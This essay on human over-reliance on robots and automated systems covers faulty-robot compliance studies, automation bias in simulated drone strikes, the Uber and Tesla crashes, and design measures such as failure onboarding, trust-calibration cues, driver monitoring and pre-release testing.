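People can comply with a faulty robot even when there is no emergency. In a 2015 study, *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had people visit a house where a companion robot behaved either correctly or erratically. The robot then asked them to do unusual things, such as throw away unopened letters or pour orange juice into a plant pot. People who had seen it malfunction rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked as those who had not. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues note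 in *Overtrusting robots* that participants carried out most of the requests, even ones that damaged property or gave away private information.

This is the clearest case of people relying on a robot more than they trusted it, because the ratings show that they had noticed the faults. But they were guests in an unfamiliar house, and the letters and the plant belonged to someone else. They may have done as the robot asked to be polite, or because they supposed the owner wanted it done. Owners would probably be less willing to do the same with their own post. Salem and colleagues found that people's willingness depended on whether they could undo the effects, which suggests that they were still thinking about consequences.

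In another experiment that Wagner describes, a robot asked students to let it through a building's secure door. The students didn't know they were in an experiment, so they had no researcher to please, and they had recently received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse for being there, 80% opened the door. Fifteen people said afterwards that they had wondered whether it was carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. Calling this overtrust seems slightly off, because they had thought of the danger but may have felt silly or rude acting on it.

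A robot's appearance may strengthen its authority. Aroyo and colleagues cite a study in which people obeyed a very humanlike robot's morally questionable requests, even when these broke rules they had already been given. A maker who wants people to question a robot should therefore be cautious about giving it a uniform or a commanding voice.

### Automation bias

Automation bias often leads people to set aside other evidence in favour of a machine's output. Unlike deference, it involves believing that the machine is right. People may then act on bad advice, or do nothing because the machine hasn't raised an alarm.

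Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people's reliance on robots with simulated drone strikes. Before starting, people saw a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

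The robot said it could make mistakes, but it did not say that its advice was random. It disagreed half the time, regardless of the right answer.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Decisions to fire or hold back that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
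| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The often-repeated finding that people changed two-thirds of their decisions applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed with them. Across all rounds, they changed about 30% of their answers in the laboratory and 35% online. The advice contained no information but still did a lot of harm. Online participants would have done better after a disagreement by tossing a coin.

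Whether they were foolish is another matter. The people online rated the robot's ability at the task well above their own (3.8 versus 2.9 out of 5). Suppose someone who is right 65% of the time believes that the robot is right 80% of the time. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and by that person's reckoning the chance that it is the robot is

0.80 × 0.35 / (0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65) = 68%

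so changing the answer makes sense. The robot's true chance of being right in a disagreement was only 35%, but nobody found out after a round whether they had been correct. The number of disagreements gave little away either. A robot that was right 80% of the time would disagree with this person in about five rounds out of 12, and the random one disagreed in about six. The mistake was to assume from the start that the robot was competent.

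People who rated the robot as more intelligent gave in to it more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as evidence that people trusted the robot's competence and were not simply deferring to it. But people gave those ratings after the task, so some may have called the robot intelligent to justify having listened to it.

The robot's random agreement was also harmful, because it made people who kept their answers about 16 percentage points more confident for no good reason. If an owner already thinks the stove is off and a robot agrees, she may become surer than she should be and not go back to check.

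The robot's body made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection. Online, people changed 68% of contested answers for a humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65% for a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. This is weak evidence against the idea that people followed the robot in the smoke because it was physically there. It also means a maker can't prevent automation bias just by making a robot look less human.

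People who kept their answers despite the robot had started out more confident than those who changed them, averaging about 66% compared with about 50%. So automation bias is probably strongest when people have the least information to judge by, which is also when they most want help.

### Trust carried over from one task to another

People also rely on a robot in one task because of what they believe about it in another. This is called a lack of functional specificity, and the sign on the evacuation robot encouraged it. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the researchers found it worrying that people believed in the robot's stated purpose even after it had made mistakes in a related task.

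How much a robot's failure at one task should lower trust in it at another depends on whether the same fault could affect both. Suppose half of all guide robots have a bad map. A robot with a bad map takes a detour 80% of the time and points to the wrong exit 60% of the time, while one with a good map does so 10% and 5% of the time. Before seeing a robot move, a visitor should put the chance that it will point to the wrong exit at about 33%. A detour raises the chance that its map is bad from 50% to 89%, and the chance that it will point to the wrong exit to 54%. If a sticky wheel had caused the detour, the visitor would have no reason to trust the robot's directions less. Most visitors can't tell a bad map from a sticky wheel, so a robot that reports the cause of a failure helps them judge which other tasks to worry about.

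There is little direct evidence on whether people make this distinction. *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) describes an experiment in which a robot had previously failed at either a related or an unrelated task. As the researchers predicted, trust seemed higher when the failure was in an unrelated task. But only nine people took part, and the researchers acknowledge flaws in the design.

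People can also trust a robot too much with a new task because it did well at another. Wagner and colleagues surveyed parents about robotic exoskeletons for children with impaired mobility. The children were under nine on average, and most parents expected them to run, jump or climb in the device. The parents may have reasoned that if it can support a child who is walking, it can support one who is climbing, although a fall from a climbing frame is far more dangerous. This fits a definition of overtrust cited by Aroyo and colleagues, which includes underestimating how serious a failure would be as well as how likely it is.

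### Complacency and the arithmetic of unseen failures

Automation bias is the tendency to think too highly of a machine's answer. People become complacent when they stop checking whether the machine is working, which Aroyo and colleagues describe as a loss of vigilance over a system that still needs attention. The standard example is the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, who let their ship drift off course for a day.

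The more reliable a robot is, the fewer chances it gives people to learn that it can fail. If it fails once in 200 uses on average, and the failures are independent, the chance that a user sees none in 100 uses is

(1 − 1/200)¹⁰⁰ = 0.61

About 61% of users will therefore have seen no failures, by chance. They have the same 39% chance as everyone else of at least one failure in their next 100 uses.

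| Failure rate | Users who see no failure in 100 uses | Users who see no failure in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | Almost none |
| 1 in 50 | 13% | Almost none |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

A robot that has succeeded 100 times in a row could still have a failure rate as high as 3%. But few people keep count, and "it has never gone wrong" is easier to remember than an upper limit on the failure rate.

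Checking a robot less often can be reasonable rather than complacent. If the robot fails 1 time in 200, the owner of the 200-euro vase can leave the room, because 0.5% is well below her break-even point of 2.5%. But she is complacent if she also stops watching when the robot carries a pan of hot oil past a child.

Whether a more reliable robot does less harm depends on how many failures people still catch. Imagine three robots, each used 10,000 times for a task that someone should supervise. The shares in the third column are invented:

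| Failure rate | Failures | Share people catch in time | Failures that do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 500 | 95% | 25 |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0% | 1 |

The second robot fails a tenth as often as the first but does slightly more harm, because its users are no longer ready to catch its failures. It would be safer than the first only if they caught more than half of them. The third is so reliable that it hardly matters whether anyone is watching. Robots in the middle are the difficult ones, because people stop paying attention to them while they still fail often enough to need watching.

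Real users may not lose attention that quickly. In the review by Patton and Wickens, reliance rose only half as fast as trust when automation became more reliable.

Users who have never seen a robot fail may also not recognise a failure. In pilot tests for the virtual evacuations, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except the place where the exit was. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another robot got stuck driving into a wall, and people didn't understand that it had failed. The researchers dropped both versions because they needed failures that people would notice. A real robot's failures may not be noticeable, and even an attentive owner could see a robot searching a cupboard for the tenth time and assume it was being thorough.

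### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car under computer control hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary. The Robot Report describes dashcam footage that shows the driver looking down seconds before the impact. In 2017 Uber had decided to put only one operator in each car, and safety drivers often spent up to eight hours alone, watching the road while the computer steered.

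The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 100 metres away, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted where she was going. The safety driver looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

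The investigators also faulted Uber. The company had designed its software to rely on the driver for emergency braking, but it did not adequately supervise its safety drivers or guard against complacency. It had also removed the second operator, who might have noticed that the driver was looking at a phone. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, since Uber automated most of the job and left one person to monitor the system, a task people do badly. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

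### Crashes with partial automation

Uber's driver was a paid employee, but drivers of partially automated cars do the same job without the training. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the NTSB, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to over-reliance on automation.

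A driver who died in Mountain View, California, in March 2018 had good reason to doubt his Tesla's Autopilot. The car had steered towards the same motorway divider on earlier trips, and he had corrected it and told people about the problem. On the day of the crash, it steered into the area in front of the divider and hit the end of the barrier, and he did nothing to stop it. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him and that he relied too much on Autopilot. Like the people in the house with the faulty robot, he knew about the fault and relied on the system anyway. Correcting the error on those earlier trips may have made it seem manageable.

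Larger investigations suggest these were not isolated cases. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 reported crashes before closing its Autopilot investigation in April 2024. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver seemed to play a part. In 59 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those, at least ten seconds before. NHTSA described a critical gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

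The problem extends beyond Tesla, whose product name may have made it worse. In early 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free system that monitors the driver with a camera, hit stationary cars at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. NHTSA reported in January 2025 that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects detected far ahead when travelling at 62 miles an hour or more, to avoid reacting to false detections. Few drivers would guess this from months of smooth motorway driving, because the system handles moving traffic well and stopped cars are rare. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with drunk driving offences, so complacency is at most part of the explanation for that crash.

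Crash investigations can show what a driver was doing in the final seconds before a crash, which no laboratory could ethically stage, but they leave out drivers who looked up in time. People also crash while using their phones in cars with no automation. To find out how much partial automation adds to the danger, investigators would need to compare how often the same drivers look away with the system on and off, and how many crashes occur per mile on similar roads in each case.

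## Preventing over-reliance

The surest way to prevent over-reliance on a robot is to build one that needs no supervision. Where that isn't possible, designers can show people how the robot fails, prompt them when they rely on it but shouldn't, check that they are paying attention, or have them make a decision before the robot acts. None of these measures works for everyone, so designers also have to measure how much over-reliance remains.

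### Removing the need to watch

Uber's safety driver in Tempe had to watch the road for hours in case the computer made a mistake. Waymo's driverless cars carry no such supervisor. IIHS reported in July 2026 that these cars have crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers, though it wants a better system for tracking their safety as they spread. The figure shows that a machine can become good enough to drive without a supervisor, but not how much safety comes from removing the supervisor, because it compares driverless cars with people driving rather than with people supervising a computer.

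A robot that works unsupervised has to stop, or switch to something safer, before it hurts anyone. Pagliarani and colleagues propose a rule for robots that touch people, based on a safety margin:

ρ = 1 − F/F_max

Here F is the contact force and F_max is the largest force acceptable for that person and situation. A margin of zero means the robot is at the limit, and a negative margin means it has exceeded it. Before each action, the robot predicts a range of possible margins and picks a pessimistic one, such as the value that only 5% of outcomes would fall below. If this value is positive, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, it uses a fallback the maker defined in advance.

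Suppose the limit for handing a cup to a patient is 50 newtons. The robot expects to press with 20 newtons, which gives a margin of 1 − 20/50 = 0.6. But the patient might lean forward, and the robot predicts a 5% chance that the force will exceed 60 newtons. The pessimistic margin is 1 − 60/50 = −0.2, so the robot puts the cup on the table instead. For a frail patient, the maker would choose a much smaller percentage than 5%. The maker also has to check the predictions against real trials, since the rule is only as reliable as the robot's forecast of what the patient will do.

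The rule fails if it makes the robot too cautious. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that robots designed only to avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that nobody can work with them. They want makers to test whether a robot becomes less cautious once the situation is clear. If it doesn't, owners will look for ways to switch off the safeguard.

A simpler way to prevent over-reliance is to restrict the robot to fewer tasks. The first tasks to leave out are those it performs only moderately reliably, because people stop watching them too soon.

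The designer can also reverse the roles, so that the person does the job and the machine steps in only when something goes wrong. Automatic emergency braking works this way. A home robot could monitor the stove while its owner cooks. She might come to depend on the backup too, but she would already be at the stove and engaged in the task when a problem arose.

### Showing people the failures first

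A person who still has to supervise a robot needs to know what a failure looks like. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing failures in training helps, using a process-control simulation in which 24 participants worked with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Exposure to the aid's failures during training significantly reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that people who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly than people who had only been told that the aid could fail. But they did not check the system any more often when the aid reported no fault.

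Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid gives no warning of a fault. They had engineering students run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft and analysed the results of 23. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid missed two of ten faults for one group and detected all ten for the other. The students then worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

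| Error in the test | Students who had only heard a warning | Students who had seen missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone did little. The first group seems to have learned almost as much from a single real failure during the test as the second group had learned from training, since the gap between the groups had nearly closed by the second miss. But seeing the aid miss faults did not protect students from its wrong diagnosis. One in five of the students who followed the diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to prove it wrong.

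These groups were small, and the test came straight after the training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible, because 18% is a large improvement on 80% but not prevention. Too many staged failures might also make an owner stop using a good robot, since Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than good experiences do.

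Pagliarani and colleagues propose a similar approach for robots, called capability onboarding. People would experience the robot's limits in structured first sessions before using it unsupervised. Drivers of partially automated cars now learn their system's limits by chance, often by watching it fail in the first few drives. The proposal also covers people who trust a robot too little. For example, a patient who expects the robot to press too hard could ask for a demonstration. Pagliarani and colleagues have not yet tested the idea.

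The spacecraft experiment suggests that such a session should include at least one example of each kind of failure the owner has to catch, including a silent one. A robot that puts shopping away could leave the freezer door ajar without mentioning it, then later put a jar of sauce in the wrong cupboard and announce that everything is in place. The robot should also tell the owner how often each failure happens in normal use, or she may conclude from two failures in ten minutes that it is too unreliable to use.

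One first-day session may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. In *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021), 110 people imagined going on safari for four weeks and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. Each day they chose between an enjoyable trip and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked almost perfectly until the fourth week, then failed on three days in a row, and the cat died if its owner had chosen the trip on all three. People's trust rose rapidly as the robot kept working, and they checked less. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little or only temporary influence compared with people's own experience. Participants went through the four weeks in a single online study with no real cat at risk, so real owners might check more. Still, weeks of reliable operation could weaken the effect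 of a first-day lesson, so a maker could repeat the session every few months.

### Prompting people when they over-rely

A prompt can come at the moment when someone relies on a robot they should doubt. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, describe how software can recognise that moment without asking anyone about trust. They define over-trust with two conditions:

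T > S and M > A

T is how likely the person thinks the machine is to succeed, and S is how likely they think they are to succeed themselves. M and A are the actual chances of success for the person and the machine. Over-trust is T > S and M > A, and under-trust is the reverse, T < S and M < A. Software can't observe T or S, but it can infer that T is greater than S if someone hands the job to the machine. The designer has to estimate M and A from tests. The software gives a cue if someone uses the machine when they would do better themselves and has also done this in at least one of the previous two tasks.

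Okamura and Yamada tested the method with an online drone simulator. People flew along a road and inspected it for potholes at a series of checkpoints, either by looking at a photograph themselves or by using the drone's automatic inspection. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints a thunderstorm began and its accuracy fell to 50%, while people's own accuracy stayed above 80%. An indicator on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout. One group got no cue, and each of the other four got a different one. The storm figures cover the tenth to fifteenth checkpoints:

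| Cue | Inspected by eye, good weather | Inspected by eye, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a cue, people hardly changed what they did, even though they could hear the thunder and see the indicator drop. All four cues led people to inspect more by eye once the storm came, but only the written message raised the share of inspections done by eye significantly above that of the group without a cue. Okamura and Yamada suggest the message worked best because it mentioned the choice itself, while the other cues only signalled that something was wrong.

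The differences in correct results were not statistically significant, but they are about the size one would expect. People were right in about 86% of their own inspections during the storm, so a group that did 63% of inspections by eye should have been right in 0.63 × 86% + 0.37 × 50% = 73% of cases. The same calculation gives 58% for the group without a cue. The experiment was probably too small to establish a gain of this size. An inspection by eye took only about five seconds longer. For every 100 inspections, the written message led to 41 more by eye, which added about three and a half minutes and produced about 12 more correct results.

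More than a third of the participants flew off course and did not finish the experiment, so the results come from the more capable or patient ones. In a second drone experiment, with 70 people, *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* found that a simple cue helped with both over-trust and under-trust.

The method has two weaknesses for a home robot. Okamura and Yamada set the drone's accuracy, so the software always had the correct figure for deciding when to warn. A real robot would have to estimate its own chance of success, and its estimates would be least accurate on unfamiliar tasks. The rule also gives no cue until the second lapse. That is sensible for potholes, where a warning about every choice would be tiresome. But a home robot carrying a 200-euro vase in the dark should warn its owner the first time they leave the room.

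### Checking that people are watching

Cars with partial automation increasingly use cameras and steering-wheel sensors to check whether the driver is paying attention. IIHS expects these systems to make sure drivers keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it. If the driver ignores warnings, the car should slow down and stop.

Few cars met this standard when the institute first tested for it. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated only one of 14 systems, Lexus's Teammate, acceptable overall. Two were marginal and 11 were poor. On driver monitoring alone, no system earned a "good" in IIHS's detailed ratings. Both of Ford's systems were acceptable, four others were marginal and eight were poor, including both of Tesla's. These ratings cover cars from 2021 to 2024, so they don't show how well the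 newest models perform. They are also based on the design of the safeguards and don't measure whether drivers with better ones have fewer crashes.

Monitoring also annoys people, especially when it is wrong. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes Tesla drivers whose cars warned them to hold the wheel when their hands were already on it. *Why's my car beeping and bonging at me?* (Gibson, November 2026), which followed a test of seven big-selling cars for the magazine Auto Express, reports that driver monitoring and speed warnings are making owners "mad". *Annoying car safety tech is a big 'turn-off' that must be stopped* (McNamara, 2026) reports that Matthew Avery of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has promised to improve such systems. The annoyance affects safety because drivers may switch the systems off. To earn a good rating from IIHS, a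 car must not be able to steer itself while its emergency braking or lane-departure warning is off.

### Watching the road and crashing anyway

Even a perfect monitor would show only where a person is looking. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when supervising drivers do watch the road. Their 106 participants, all Volvo employees, sat at the wheel of a self-driving car for half an hour as it followed another car round a Swedish test track at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved to reveal an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either a rubbish bag or a stationary inflatable car.

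The first 30 drivers got no reminders to pay attention. Eleven of them looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Their car braked by itself.

The other 76 drivers got reminders whenever they looked away too much, and their car did not brake for the obstacle. The reminders worked as intended, and people kept their eyes on the road much more. But 21 of the 76 still crashed:

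| Preparation | Reminders | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 5 of 16 |
| Half-hour class | Eyes on the road | 7 of 30 |
| Half-hour class | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 |

The class had told people that the car could not detect objects on the road, and had included a video of a driver steering around one. Most had also glimpsed the obstacle on a bend several seconds earlier. Neither the class nor the rule about hands significantly changed the number of crashes.

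In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) looked more closely at the same 76 drivers. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who had put high trust in the car to deal with the obstacle, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. Drivers with high trust typically began steering 1.1 seconds before they reached the obstacle (21 metres at 70 km/h), compared with 1.9 seconds (37 metres) for those with low trust. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

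People rated their trust after the event, so some who crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they had done nothing. The setting could also have made them too relaxed. They were on their employer's test track with a safety driver in the back seat, and a few said they had assumed that hitting the object wouldn't be dangerous. The crash rate on a real road could be quite different. But the experiment does show that a driver who sees a hazard won't always respond to it. Half an hour of faultless driving seems to have influenced the drivers more than half an hour in class.

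Seeing a different failure didn't prepare people either. For the 16 drivers with the manual, the car had drifted out of its lane 15 minutes before the obstacle appeared. Six did nothing about the drift, and five later hit the rubbish bag. Similarly, students in the spacecraft experiment who had learned to look for missed faults still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Monitoring might be more useful for identifying at-risk drivers early. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis in which 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road earlier in the drive. Slow responses to the reminders were another warning sign. A car that detected these signs could stop steering for that driver instead of sending another reminder. Similarly, a home robot could turn off the heat and wait if its owner keeps glancing at her phone while it fries something.

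### Having people decide first

Some people who watch a robot work never decide for themselves whether it is right, because watching doesn't require them to. A designer can have the robot ask for the user's decision before it acts or gives its opinion. For example, a laundry robot could ask its owner whether a jumper can go in the dryer before showing its own answer. If the two answers differ, the owner has a reason to read the label. With an ordinary confirmation button, the owner sees the robot's answer first and can approve it without thinking.

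For robots, the evidence on such checks is mostly indirect. IIHS rates a car's safeguards as good only if the driver must start or confirm every automated lane change. Of the 14 systems it rated, 12 were good on this point, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving were poor. IIHS accepts either starting or confirming a lane change, although starting one is closer to a real decision.

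People may abandon their own decision even if they make it before hearing the robot's. In the simulated drone strikes that Holbrook and colleagues studied, everyone committed to an answer first, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. They had no way to find out who was right. Deciding first probably works better when people can find out, as they can by checking a care label.

Like explanations, questions take up the owner's time. One six-second question for each of 30 tasks a day takes about 18 hours a year. If the owner's time is worth 50 cents a minute, each question costs 5 cents, so questions are worth asking only if they save more than that on average.

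Suppose the robot fails in 5% of tasks and the question prevents 30% of those failures. For a 20-euro dish, the question saves 0.05 × 0.30 × €20 = 30 cents on average, six times its cost. For a 50-cent sock, it saves less than a cent.

Those savings depend on the owner thinking about her answer. If she hears the question so often that she says yes out of habit, it might prevent only 5% of failures. The saving on the dish would then fall to 5 cents, and the question would no longer be worth asking. A robot that asked only about the two riskiest tasks of the day would use a little over an hour of her time a year, and she would be more likely to take each question seriously.

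### A test before release

Makers can test whether these measures work by staging failures and counting how many of them users notice. Suppose a company wants to sell a feature that puts away the weekly shopping, but in 2% of uses the robot leaves the freezer door ajar, which spoils 60 euros' worth of food unless the owner notices. Checking the door is worthwhile when the failure rate is above 0.83%, so an owner who doesn't check is relying on the robot too much.

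The company decides to accept at most one spoiled freezer in 200 uses. This determines how much over-reliance it can tolerate:

highest acceptable over-reliance = accepted rate of harm / robot's failure rate = (1/200) / (1/50) = 25%

The company recruits 300 homes and gives each owner the first session on the robot's limits. In every home, the robot deliberately leaves the door ajar once, and a small motor closes it after ten minutes if the owner hasn't. This happens in the first week in half the homes and in the eighth week in the others. The company shouldn't stage both failures in the same home, because the first would teach the owner to check, as it taught the students in the spacecraft experiment.

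The company also counts under-reliance and sets a limit of 15%, because the feature would otherwise save people too little work. A quick look at the freezer door doesn't count towards it. The results might be:

| | First week | Eighth week | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance: staged failures that owners missed | 18 of 150 (12%) | 42 of 150 (28%) | 25% |
| Under-reliance: jobs that owners needlessly did themselves | 22% | 6% | 15% |

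Owners did too much themselves at first and checked too little by the end. A combined score would not show this change, because the average of the two errors is 17% in both weeks.

A result could fall just below the 25% limit by chance, so the company should require the whole 95% interval to be below it. With 150 homes, that allows no more than 27 missed failures. The first-week result passes, with an interval of 8% to 18%, so the company would have approved the feature if the test had ended then. The eighth-week result fails, with an interval of 21% to 36%, so the company should hold the feature back.

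The best response is probably to fit a spring that closes the freezer door, so that nobody needs to check it. If the company instead halved the robot's failure rate to 1 in 100, the acceptable level of over-reliance would rise to 50%, and 28% would pass as long as people didn't become less careful with the better robot. The company could also add a reminder for owners who have stopped looking at the door. Either change needs a new test in new homes. If the robot also advises people on which food has gone off, the company has to test this separately by staging wrong advice, since people who check the door may still believe the advice.

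Volunteers who know they are in a trial probably check more than ordinary customers do, so the company also needs a rule for withdrawing the feature after release. If 5,000 homes used it once a week, the robot would leave about 100 doors ajar each week. If owners missed 12% of them, 12 freezers would spoil, and at 28% the number would rise to 28. The accepted rate of one in 200 uses allows 25 a week. With the owners' permission, a sensor on the door could count the cases they miss, and the company could commit in advance to switching the feature off if the total exceeds 100 in any four weeks.
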